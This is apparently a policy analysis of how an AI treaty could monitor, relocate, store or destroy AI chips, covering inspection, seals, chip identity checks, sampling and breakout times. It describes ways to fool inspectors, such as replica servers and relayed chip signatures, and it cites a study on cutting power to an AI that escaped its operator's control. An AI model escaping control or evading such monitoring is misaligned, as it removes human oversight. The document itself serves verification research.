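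A chip program could pay small owners from a price list and negotiate with the few companies that hold most of the chips. Auctions fit less well because owners would offer their least useful chips first, while the most urgent task under a treaty is to control the largest modern clusters. Auctions would work better for surplus chips already in monitored storage, where the order of purchase matters less.

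The buyback would also be much larger relative to the economy than Australia's, which cost less than a tenth of 1 percent of the country's yearly output. Buying the American share of the chip stock, about 72 percent, would cost $480 billion to $610 billion, or about 1.4 to 1.8 percent of American yearly output. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, America's biggest technology companies will spend more than that on computing clusters in 2026. Destroyed chips would bring no money back, unlike the uranium from Soviet warheads, which the United States bought and sold on as reactor fuel.

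### Should owners bear part of the loss?

Owners knew they were taking a risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. A company whose leader expects that much danger has reason to expect that governments might intervene. Many older chips have also earned back their purchase price. Full compensation also encourages overbuilding. *The Taking of Land* (1984), by the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro, showed that owners invest too much in property the state may take if they know it will repay them in full.

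The case for still paying owners is mainly practical. A treaty depends on owners declaring their chips, and those who expect to lose everything have a reason to hide them, sue, or fund a political campaign against ratification. Even a small share of the chips, if hidden, could be enough for a banned training run. The argument about known risks is also weaker for a hospital or university that bought two servers and never tried to build superintelligence. Governments also encouraged much of the investment with tax breaks and faster permits.

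The practical argument for paying owners is strongest for small owners, who can hide chips most easily and whose chips would cost relatively little to buy. It is weaker for the largest companies, whose data centers are visible from space. A reasonable compromise would be to pay small owners the full market price on the valuation date, and large companies the depreciated purchase price with nothing for lost profits. In the United States, a court might still award a large company the full market value if the government took its chips instead of ordering it to switch them off or destroy them.

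## Moving the chips and housing them

Most AI chips would stay where they are. Scher and colleagues propose turning existing data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities by adding cameras, tamper-evident equipment and better physical security. They expect these sites to keep serving customers in the meantime. Chips would leave a large site only if nobody could secure or monitor the building. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a smaller number of guarded sites.

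### The clusters in between

The plan does not specify what happens to clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under its timetable, authorities would be monitoring them by day 10. The plan mentions moving only clusters below 1,000, so these larger ones might stay where they are.

By a rough calculation, moving a small cluster to a site that already has inspectors is cheaper than inspecting it where it is. Suppose each site needs one American and one Chinese inspector present around the clock. Allowing for nights, weekends and leave, that takes about ten people, who might cost $2 million a year whatever the size of the site. On the cost estimates above, moving a cluster costs about $1,800 per H100-equivalent, including two months of lost use. Moving 1,000 H100-equivalents would therefore pay for itself in 11 months. Moving 10,000 would take nine years to pay for itself, which is longer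 than the chips are likely to last. If chips last three to six years, moving is cheaper for clusters of up to roughly 3,300 to 6,700 H100-equivalents. Replacing some of the inspectors with cameras would lower that limit.

Monitoring also depends on the building. Inspectors can watch 3,000 chips in a locked hall fairly easily, but not if the same chips are scattered among other tenants' equipment.

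### Moving one cluster

A company with 25 eight-chip H100 servers in its office building, for example, has to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval before moving them. Meanwhile, it can list serial numbers and copy its data. The chips' memory is erased when the power goes off, but each server also has about 30 terabytes of drive storage. Copying all 750 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a week. Staff can then wipe the drives, or remove and keep them.

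On moving day, technicians shut down the 25 servers, label the cables, and unplug them. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms, so they use a lift to take it out of its rack. They pack the servers in padded crates because a hard knock can loosen the heavy heat sinks on the chips. Inspectors check the serial numbers and seal the crates, which fit in half a truck.

At the new site, the servers have to warm to room temperature before anyone switches them on, or condensation could damage them. Each server can draw 10 kilowatts, as much as many older data centers supply to a whole rack, so the company may need 25 racks instead of seven. Technicians connect the servers and the monitoring equipment, then run everything at full load for a day or two to find faults. Finally, the company gets new network addresses and login keys and checks that its software works. All this might take two weeks. The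 company would spend the rest of the two months waiting for space, power and crews.

Chips that break during the move could be hard to replace. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

Liquid-cooled racks need more care. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and thousands of copper cables join its chips into one machine, so movers would normally keep it in one piece. Technicians first have to drain the coolant and cap the pipes, and someone has to check that floors, ramps and elevators can bear the weight. The new site needs a much stronger electrical supply and its own cooling loop, which technicians must flush and test for leaks before they turn on the power. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment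 of AI-based climate solutions*, the IEA projects that by 2027 one advanced rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Most such racks are probably in large data centers that would stay where they are, but a single rack is a covered cluster, so a company that owned just one would have to move it.

### Two million chips

Nobody has published a count of the chips in small clusters, so the table uses two million H100s as an example, which would be about 4 percent of the estimated stock at the end of 2026. It compares moving those H100s with moving the same computing power in GB200 racks, and assumes that a truck carries 52 crated servers or ten racks.

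| | H100 servers | GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 250,000 | 12,200 |
| Weight before packing | 32,500 tonnes | 17,000 tonnes |
| Truckloads | 4,800 | 1,220 |
| Power before cooling | 2.6 gigawatts | 1.5 gigawatts |

An H100 draws 700 watts by itself. Its share of the server's fans, ordinary processors and network cards brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts. Cooling and electrical losses might add another quarter, for a total of about 3.3 gigawatts for all the chips.

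Enough trucks should be easy to find. After the 14 days' notice, 106 of the agreement's 120 days remain, so movers would have to send only about 45 truckloads a day worldwide. Technicians are harder to find. If each server takes 20 hours of work from unplugging to final tests, the job would keep more than 8,000 of them busy for the whole period. If the average cluster has 200 chips, there would also be 10,000 separate moves, and the technical body would have to approve almost a hundred a day.

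### Finding the power

The chips already use this electricity where they are, so moving them would add little to world demand. But the move would free power across thousands of offices and server rooms, while the monitored sites would need it in a few places.

The amount of power is modest by the industry's standards. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). Two million H100s would fill about six sites of average size. The outlook also expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Running at full load all year, the relocated chips would use about 29 terawatt-hours, or about 6 percent of what data centers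 use today.

The difficulty is getting that much power to the right places within 120 days. The outlook warns that AI is straining grids and equipment supply chains. *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the agency's work, reports that developers wait two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of power plants at data centers, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms and data centers, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

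A government that started building receiving sites only when the treaty took effect would miss the deadline by years. Scher and colleagues want states to prepare these sites beforehand. They acknowledge that moving chips could take longer than finding them because states may need to build new capacity.

Existing buildings might be enough, though. At the 2026 rate, chipmakers ship about 2.8 million H100-equivalents a month. If the treaty slowed deliveries, halls meant for a month or two of new chips could house the old ones instead. But many of those halls are designed for liquid cooling and would need extra equipment for air-cooled servers.

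The ban on large training runs would also leave many chips idle. The whole stock draws roughly 52 gigawatts, so switching off about 6 percent of it would free enough power. The owner of a small cluster could then use machines already running at a large site, while the owner's servers went into a warehouse. Article V of the agreement does not mention such swaps, but they would avoid most of the installation work.

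### Warehouses

Chips in a warehouse need little more than dry air, lighting and guards. With two servers to a pallet and pallets stacked three high, 250,000 servers would take up about 125,000 square meters, the size of one very large distribution center. If the building used as much electricity per square meter as an ordinary American warehouse, it would draw about 1 megawatt. The same servers, installed but idle, might draw a fifth of their full load, or about 500 megawatts before cooling. Even switched off, they would still tie up racks and possibly a grid connection.

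Warehouse storage also gives other states more warning of a restart. Anyone restarting two million H100s would first have to find 3.3 gigawatts of power and install the servers, whereas chips left connected in a data hall could be running within hours. But owners lose all use of their chips unless someone offers them a swap. Putting so many chips in one building also increases the damage from a fire or theft. Several smaller warehouses would be safer, but they would need more guards and inspectors.

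### Where the sites may be

Inspectors have to be able to reach every monitored facility. The agreement's suggested limit, given as an example, is 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A car can cover about 1,000 kilometers in that time on good roads, so the limit would exclude few places other than some remote sites with cheap hydropower or cold air. The 12 hours do not include the flight or any delay at the border. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned training run in less than three hours, so large sites would need inspectors already there or equipment that raises an alarm.

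The agreement also says that states must not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, but it gives no maximum. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 cameras to help monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Putting ten inspectors at each of 700 AI sites would take 7,000 people, so a chip inspectorate would probably have to rely on cameras too. Fewer sites would need fewer inspectors, but each site would need a larger grid connection, and an outage at one would cut off more users. Each site would also hold more chips that its host government could seize.

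Separating AI chips from other computers would cost cloud customers the most. They often keep databases and ordinary servers next to their AI chips, and would have to duplicate that equipment or send data over longer links. A locked room with its own power meter and network connection might provide much of the benefit at lower cost.

Neither the MIRI agreement nor the companion draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website requires sites to be far from cities. Both give as reasons that authorities could probably shut down a data center without much collateral damage, and that many data centers are already near cities. But under Scher and colleagues' timetable, some large sites may eventually have to move away from population centers. Moving them would cost much more than following the other rules. By the estimates above, moving a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about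 $180 million, plus nearly $900 million for new buildings, cooling and power connections.

### Users who need machines nearby

Scher and colleagues do not consider remote access overly onerous, but some users would find it harder than others.

A hospital that uses AI to read scans would rarely notice that the chips were far away, since a 500-megabyte scan takes about four seconds to send over a one-gigabit line. The greater risk is that the line fails during an emergency, so a hospital would want a second connection and some chips on site. It could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without inspectors, which is enough for many existing medical models. But all departments in one building would share that allowance, and a single B200 server would exceed it.

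A hospital that already has 24 H100s might not be able to comply by keeping 16 and sending eight to a monitored facility. Article V forbids states from splitting a covered cluster so that it no longer counts as one, which, read literally, would rule this out. The drafters could fix this by letting owners keep a permitted number of chips if the rest go to a monitored facility. The agreement's exceptions for medical technology concern training runs and would not let a hospital keep a larger cluster.

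Many university researchers already use distant supercomputers, and several universities could share a monitored facility on one campus. Laboratories with microscopes or telescopes that produce terabytes of data a day would need fast connections. The technical body may restrict the bandwidth between chips and a data center's network to make prohibited training harder, which could slow these laboratories' work. Researchers who study the hardware itself need to open the machines, so they would have to either stay below the limit or work inside a monitored facility.

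Armed forces are the hardest to bring under monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. The agreement therefore allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less access for foreign inspectors, but it still requires proof that nobody is using them for prohibited AI work. Scher and colleagues warn that states might see different rules for different sites as unfair. A suspicious state would also expect a secret project to be at the sites where inspectors see least.

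The rules work especially badly for ships and field units. A warship with more than 16 H100-equivalents on board would be a covered cluster that moves every day, and its navy could not realistically announce each voyage 14 days ahead. The agreement lets states report emergency transfers afterward, but routine patrols are not emergencies. The simplest solution would be to keep each ship or mobile unit below the limit and put larger military clusters at declared bases.

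## Keeping track of chips in transit and in storage

Once chips start moving to guarded sites and warehouses, inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each chip was, who held it and which seals secured it. The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body demand one for any transfer but doesn't specify what it should contain.

The agreement's other transfer rules are more definite. Each move requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors can watch the move and have access to transport hubs and the records kept there. If chips cross a border, the sending and receiving governments must agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt.

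States must update their national registers at least every 90 days, but this is too slow to detect thefts without other checks, because about 130 H100s could complete a banned training run in that time. Each transfer therefore needs its own paperwork, including a receipt that inspectors can match to the dispatch record within a day or so.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing a similar system in stages, starting with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then adding a chain of custody with random audits, and finally adding security features inside the chips.

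### One pallet, from rack to store

Suppose a pallet with two H100 servers leaves an office building for a warehouse. The servers hold 16 chips in total, the most anyone may keep without inspectors, so a thief who took two such pallets would have a covered cluster. The table shows one way to handle the move.

| Step | Record | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and approval | Serial numbers, route, dates, destination | Chips missing from the register, or a move nobody approved |
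| Identity check at the rack | Each chip's reply to a test, matched to its serial number | Dummies, swapped chips, errors in the register |
| Sealing | Seal number, reference photographs, weight of the crates | Later opening of a crate |
| Escort | Times, stops, and a signature at each handover | Detours and unexplained delays |
| Arrival check | Condition of seals and crates, weight, signed receipt | Loss or tampering on the road |
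| Periodic re-inspection | Shelf position, seal readings, results of random tests | Removal or replacement since the last visit |

Inspectors should check the chips before technicians switch the servers off, because the most reliable test needs power. Someone then has to keep the servers in sight until the crates are sealed. If someone swapped the servers during those few hours, the wrong machines would be sealed in the crates, and later checks of the seal would not detect the swap.

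If a seal is damaged on arrival, inspectors can open the crates and test all 16 chips again. Weighing catches an empty crate but not one filled with scrap of the right weight.

Sending inspectors to both ends of every move would take a lot of people, since owners in the earlier example of two million H100s would make almost a hundred moves a day. Sweden faces a similar problem with its planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where sealed casks will arrive about once a day for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, nuclear inspectors already let a plant's operator either apply seals or remove them, but not both. Under the same rule, chip owners could seal their own crates, and inspectors at the warehouse would open them and test the chips. The inspectors would find out if a chip was missing, but not whether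 it disappeared before or after the crate was sealed.

Under Article VI, inspectors track new chips through production, sale, transfer and installation, much as American and Soviet inspectors once watched the gates of missile plants.

### Telling one chip from another

The Supermicro smuggling case shows why counting servers is not enough. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent real servers to China and set out thousands of nonworking replicas for auditors to inspect (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Before a visit by the Commerce Department, they allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Supermicro's compliance team had earlier recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment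 to China*, 2026). One defendant has pleaded guilty, while Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

If every server at the site was a replica, an auditor could have exposed the scheme by switching on any one of them. A printed serial number doesn't prove that a server is genuine, because the sticker or metal plate that carries it can be attached to a replica.

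A secret key inside the chip is much better evidence of its identity. Nvidia gives each H100 its own key during manufacture and signs a certificate for it. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Copying the key requires extracting it from the silicon, which is difficult but perhaps possible for a capable state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security problem for remote location checks, and identity checks by inspectors have the same weakness. The maker could also have kept a copy of the key or issued certificates for chips that don't exist, so a government that distrusts a foreign chipmaker's sales list would have reason to distrust its keys too.

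Chips can also be identified by small differences that arise in manufacturing. For example, when the chips are powered on, some memory cells tend to start as a one in one chip and as a zero in another. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physically unclonable function, although some can be cloned. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues copied a memory fingerprint of this kind onto a second chip by editing its transistors with an ion beam. Doing that for thousands of AI chips would be very laborious. The more practical obstacle to using these fingerprints is that inspectors generally can't read them from today's AI chips without the maker's help.

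*Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training overview from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes a tag made of reflective mineral particles in clear plastic. The particles form a random pattern that inspectors can record and read on site, and that is extremely hard to duplicate. If glued across the edge of a chip and onto its circuit board, such a tag could identify the pair without power.

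| Identifier | Can someone copy it? | Does the chip need power? | Must inspectors trust the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Easily | No | Yes, for the list of genuine numbers |
| Stored key | Only by extracting it, unless the maker kept a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Electrical fingerprint | With great effort | Yes | Usually, to get a reading |
| Surface pattern or glued tag | With great effort, but someone might transfer it | No | No |

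The cheapest reliable approach is probably to check the key once, while the server is still running, and attach a tag at the same time. Inspectors could then rely mostly on the tag during later visits.

Even a correct signature doesn't prove that the chip is in the room, because a dummy server with a hidden radio could pass the inspector's random number to the real chip elsewhere and return that chip's signature. Inspectors should therefore test servers on their own bench, with no outside connection, and make each chip run a known calculation at full speed.

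### Seals, cameras and containers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used the same basic seal since the 1960s. A wire passes through the container's lid or latch, and its ends lock inside a small copper and brass cap. A Sandia engineer told Nuclear Engineering International that technicians scratch the inside of the cap, add solder, and photograph the result before the seal is used. An inspector later cuts the wire and takes the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. An intact, genuine seal means that nobody opened the container by that route, but inspectors learn this only after the seal reaches Vienna.

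A newer aluminum and plastic seal shortens the wait because an inspector can check the patterns etched into its parts on the spot with a handheld reader, according to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology Demonstrated*. Two million H100s in storage would fill 125,000 pallets. Sealing each pallet would take more than four times the 27,900 seals of all kinds that the agency verified in 2021. Putting 20 pallets in each locked steel container would cut the number of seals to about 6,250, but inspectors would have to retest 320 chips if a single seal broke.

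Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fiber and record when anyone opens the loop and how long it stays open. Some report by radio, and batteries in the models that Sandia describes last from 18 months to five years. Electronic seals suit trucks because inspectors can tell from the time of an opening which driver or depot to question. Adhesive paper seals are reliable for only about a day, which is long enough to protect a tested server until its crate is ready.

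Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 types of seals. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Johnston reported that one practiced person with cheap tools could open and reclose nearly all of them without obvious traces, usually within minutes. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably better. Johnston recommended training inspectors to look for the marks that particular attacks leave. The attackers in these tests worked undisturbed in a laboratory, whereas a thief in a warehouse would also have to avoid guards and cameras.

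A seal also protects only the opening it closes. Someone could cut through the back of a crate and repair the hole without touching the seal, so a plain wooden crate would be a poor choice for AI chips. Sandia's overview warned that containers were getting too little attention, and listed several ways to check them. For instance, electrical measurements can reveal cutting or rewelding in a metal wall, and layers of printed shrink-wrap are hard to replace exactly.

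Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. The interval between pictures has to be shorter than the fastest possible theft, and inspectors need at least two pictures of a moving object to tell whether it was going in or out. A forklift might remove a pallet in a minute, so a picture every 20 seconds would be reasonable. Cameras work best where little moves, so they suit a warehouse better than a data hall where technicians replace parts every day. Because cameras can fail or lose their view, nuclear inspectors sometimes use two independent systems, such as seals and cameras, so that no single fault or trick should defeat both. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a store for dry spent fuel in Brazil as a recent example of this practice.

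### How many servers to test

Inspectors can't unpack and switch on every server at each visit, so they test a random sample. If a share *f* of the servers are substitutes and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

The earlier figures for spot checks of sales records come from this formula. If 1 percent of the chips are substitutes, the probability that 300 tests find at least one is P = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are substitutes, the chance falls to 26 percent. Repeated visits help if the substitutes stay where they are. Four visits with 300 tests each would raise the 26 percent chance to 70 percent.

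It is better to base the sample size on the number of missing servers that would matter than on a percentage, because a small percentage of a large store can be a large loss. If a store holds *N* servers and *D* are substitutes, inspectors need roughly N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one substitute. The table applies this formula to a store of 250,000 eight-chip servers, or two million H100s.

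| Substitute servers | H100s missing | Tests needed | Time for the missing chips to complete a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (1%) | 20,000 | 300 | 14 hours |
| 250 (0.1%) | 2,000 | 2,980 | 6 days |
| 25 (0.01%) | 200 | 28,200 | 58 days |
| 3 | 24 | 158,000 | 16 months |

Sampling is good at detecting large thefts but poor at detecting small ones. If each test takes an hour and the storage site has ten test benches, inspectors need 30 hours to test the sample in the first row and more than three months of round-the-clock work to test the one in the third.

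Seals are quicker to check. At one minute per seal, ten inspectors could read the seals on all 125,000 pallets in about five weeks, if the pallets are stacked with their seals within reach. A sensible plan would be to test every chip once before it goes into storage, then read all the seals regularly and power up a few hundred servers at each visit.

These numbers assume that the host can't predict which servers inspectors will choose and that the test never misses a substitute. If the test misses one in five, inspectors need about 373 tests instead of 300 to find a substitute when 1 percent of the servers are substitutes.

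### When the record breaks

Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Iran has broken it several times, in different ways.

In 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it was restarting work on uranium conversion and removed the agency's seals. The seals served their purpose, since everybody knew they had been removed. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that the agency's board held an emergency meeting within days and found Iran in noncompliance that September. Iran removed more seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and the board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February. This process took about six months. A large data center could finish a banned run within hours, so a chip treaty would need a much faster response. Crated chips would leave more time to respond, because someone has to install them before they can be used.

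In 2022 Iran removed cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had used to monitor Iranian centrifuge workshops. The removal was obvious, but the agency later reported that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

The present gap is worse. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had, by the IAEA's estimate, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. That November, the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many sites the strikes had spared. But Iran has not let them into the bombed facilities since the attacks, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). A new war in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites, and in the most recent quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power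 plant, according to *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has not let anyone inspect it, so the IAEA has never had a baseline for the site. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

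Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A chip treaty could face the same problem, because a register of chip locations could be used to choose targets, and the MIRI agreement allows other states to bomb hardware as a last resort. A government that expected an attack would have a reason to stop updating its register just when other states most wanted the information.

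To rebuild a baseline, the IAEA's director general asked Iran for updated descriptions of the damaged facilities and a special report on its enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors would then measure the uranium and compare it with the amounts they last verified. The result will probably have a margin of error, because uranium can be divided, blended or buried under rubble.

Chips would be easier to recount. After a gap in monitoring, the state would declare every chip it held, and inspectors would test each one and check its key against the last reliable register. Each chip that passed would be accounted for, and the serial numbers left on the register would identify the missing chips.

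The recount would not show how the chips had been used during the gap. Uranium enriched during such a gap still exists afterward, and inspectors may eventually find it. A chip that has trained a prohibited model looks the same as one that has been idle, and the model fits on a few disks. If the seals on a crate are intact and the cameras kept recording, inspectors can reasonably conclude that the chips inside were not used. If chips were connected to power during the gap, inspectors would have to look for the model through interviews, electricity records and intelligence.

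## Whether to destroy surplus chips, store them or let them run

Inspectors may be tracking more chips than a treaty's permitted uses require. Governments could let the surplus chips run under monitoring, seal them in storage without power, or destroy them. The table compares these choices using the earlier cost estimates for the stock at the end of 2026.

| | Monitored use | Sealed storage | Destruction |
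|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the chips could be misused | Hours | Weeks or months, to find power and install them | As long as it takes to make new ones |
| Monitoring | Continuous, inside working data centers | Seals, cameras and sample tests | Once for each chip, plus a watch on the factories |
| Lost benefit | Banned training and research | All use while in storage | All use, permanently |
| Can governments reverse it? | Yes, at once | Yes, after reinstallation | Only by buying new chips |
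| Owner's loss per H100-equivalent | Small, unless the chips mainly trained models | About $5,000 a year | $13,000 to $16,000, once |

On these figures, storing chips for three years costs an owner about as much as destroying them, but the owner still has the chips at the end.

Destruction delays a state only until it can replace the chips. At the 2026 rate, chipmakers would replace two million H100-equivalents in about three weeks and the world's entire stock in about 19 months. A state acting alone would need longer. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them. Even so, destroying chips while the factories keep working would gain little time unless inspectors controlled where the new chips went.

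### Why the MIRI agreement keeps the chips

Letting states keep chips would keep today's AI models available. Scher and colleagues also see it as a reason for states to join, because the agreement would deny chips to countries outside it. They compare this to nuclear safeguards, which let countries without nuclear weapons run reactors if inspectors can confirm that the purpose is peaceful.

The drawback is a short breakout time, compared with the decade or more that they think rebuilding might take if governments removed both the chips and the factories. The estimate of a decade or more is a judgment, not a calculation, and it assumes that algorithms stop improving. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade, and ordinary computers might then be enough. The agreement would therefore still need its restrictions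 on research if the chips were destroyed.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors can track AI chips and check what they are being used for, so they do not find the longer breakout time from destroying all the chips clearly worth the loss. This argument depends on how well inspectors can do that checking.

### Telling training from ordinary use

That ability is still limited. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. If states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off until better tools allowed a restart, and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. David claims no expertise, but several specialists have reached similar conclusions about the tools.

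Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which would establish that chips are running only permitted models, from training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification is probably harder but would let some training continue. Plan A recommends starting with inference-only verification. Lui supports work on it but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it.

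The main difficulty is that an operator could train a model with computing power that it had declared as inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three remedies, at least one of which would have to work for its author to be confident of slowing training substantially:

- The operator proves that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory, which leaves little room for anything else.
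- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
- Inspectors rerun enough of the outputs to keep hidden messages below 0.01 percent of the data, so that chips cannot secretly exchange training updates.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists, so regulators rely on developers' own reports. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation followed the rules while keeping the data secret. Recent policy studies consider such proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system meant to work sooner, which uses network taps to record the work. Each side would rerun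 the recorded work on its own computers and they would compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's digital equipment.

Another approach is to audit how a company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job, with the chips and hours it used, and publish totals that auditors have checked. In their example, a company cuts research on AI capabilities from 66 percent of its computing power to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, think the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

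An error of 6 percent would be tolerable for a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but far too large for the MIRI agreement, which bans any training run above a fixed size. If an operator could misreport 6 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could secretly train on 6,000 of them, enough to complete a banned run in two days.

Delaying training by other means, such as limiting how companies use new models internally, would still require verifying how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every measure short of shutting off the chips needs verified reports of this use, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring.

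Inference may also become a problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Models have improved a great deal since then. The more capable they are when a treaty takes effect, the weaker the case for letting surplus chips run them with little oversight.

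### Switching off and storing

If governments had to shut down all AI data centers, it would cost at least $260 billion a year in lost use, according to the earlier estimate, and people would lose AI services they rely on. A treaty could reduce the loss by letting chips at the best-monitored sites keep running and idling only the rest.

Idle chips could stay in their racks, but an outside authority could not rely on cutting the electricity to keep them off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A new statute could authorize a faster cutoff, but backup generators could still keep the chips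 running.

Taking the chips out of the racks is safer, because other states would probably notice the work of reinstalling and powering them. Governments could also return stored chips to permitted use once verification tools are ready, which *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests will take a few years. However, a government that controls the warehouse might seize the chips.

### Miscounting before a deep cut

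Under a simpler deal, the United States and China would each destroy a fixed share of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can confirm that it never trains a model. But each side would need to know how many chips the other had to begin with.

Suppose inspectors count 100 chips and miss another five. If the deal requires a 90 percent cut, the owner destroys 90 and keeps 10, plus the five that nobody counted. That makes 15, half as many again as intended. (If the inspectors miss 5 percent of the true total instead, the owner keeps 14.5 percent of it, which is nearly the same.) In general, if the uncounted chips are a share *h* of those counted and the cut is *c*, the owner exceeds the allowance by

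h / (1 − c).

The same five chips matter more as the cut gets deeper.

| Cut | Chips allowed | Chips kept | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 75% | 25 | 30 | 20% |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 95% | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 6 | 500% |

The problem is also worse for China than for the United States. Based on the shares given earlier, the United States would have roughly 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 5 million. If 5 percent of each country's stock went uncounted, that would be 1.9 million in the United States, more than three times what China would be allowed to keep after a 90 percent cut, and only about 260,000 in China.

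Supporters of such a deal reply that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5 percent, and that this is accurate enough for a modest cut. They don't expect governments to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records should exist for most of the stock. Each government could also show the other its chips during the negotiations.

The 5 percent figure is open to doubt. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50 percent, and spies may not do much better than independent researchers in the next few years. China could reasonably distrust American chipmakers' records, and the United States could distrust Huawei's. A crisis would also leave little time to settle disagreements. With an error of 10 percent, the margin used earlier for world production, a 90 percent cut would leave twice as many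 chips as intended. If both sides accepted shipping records accurate to 1 percent, the cut would leave only a tenth more than intended.

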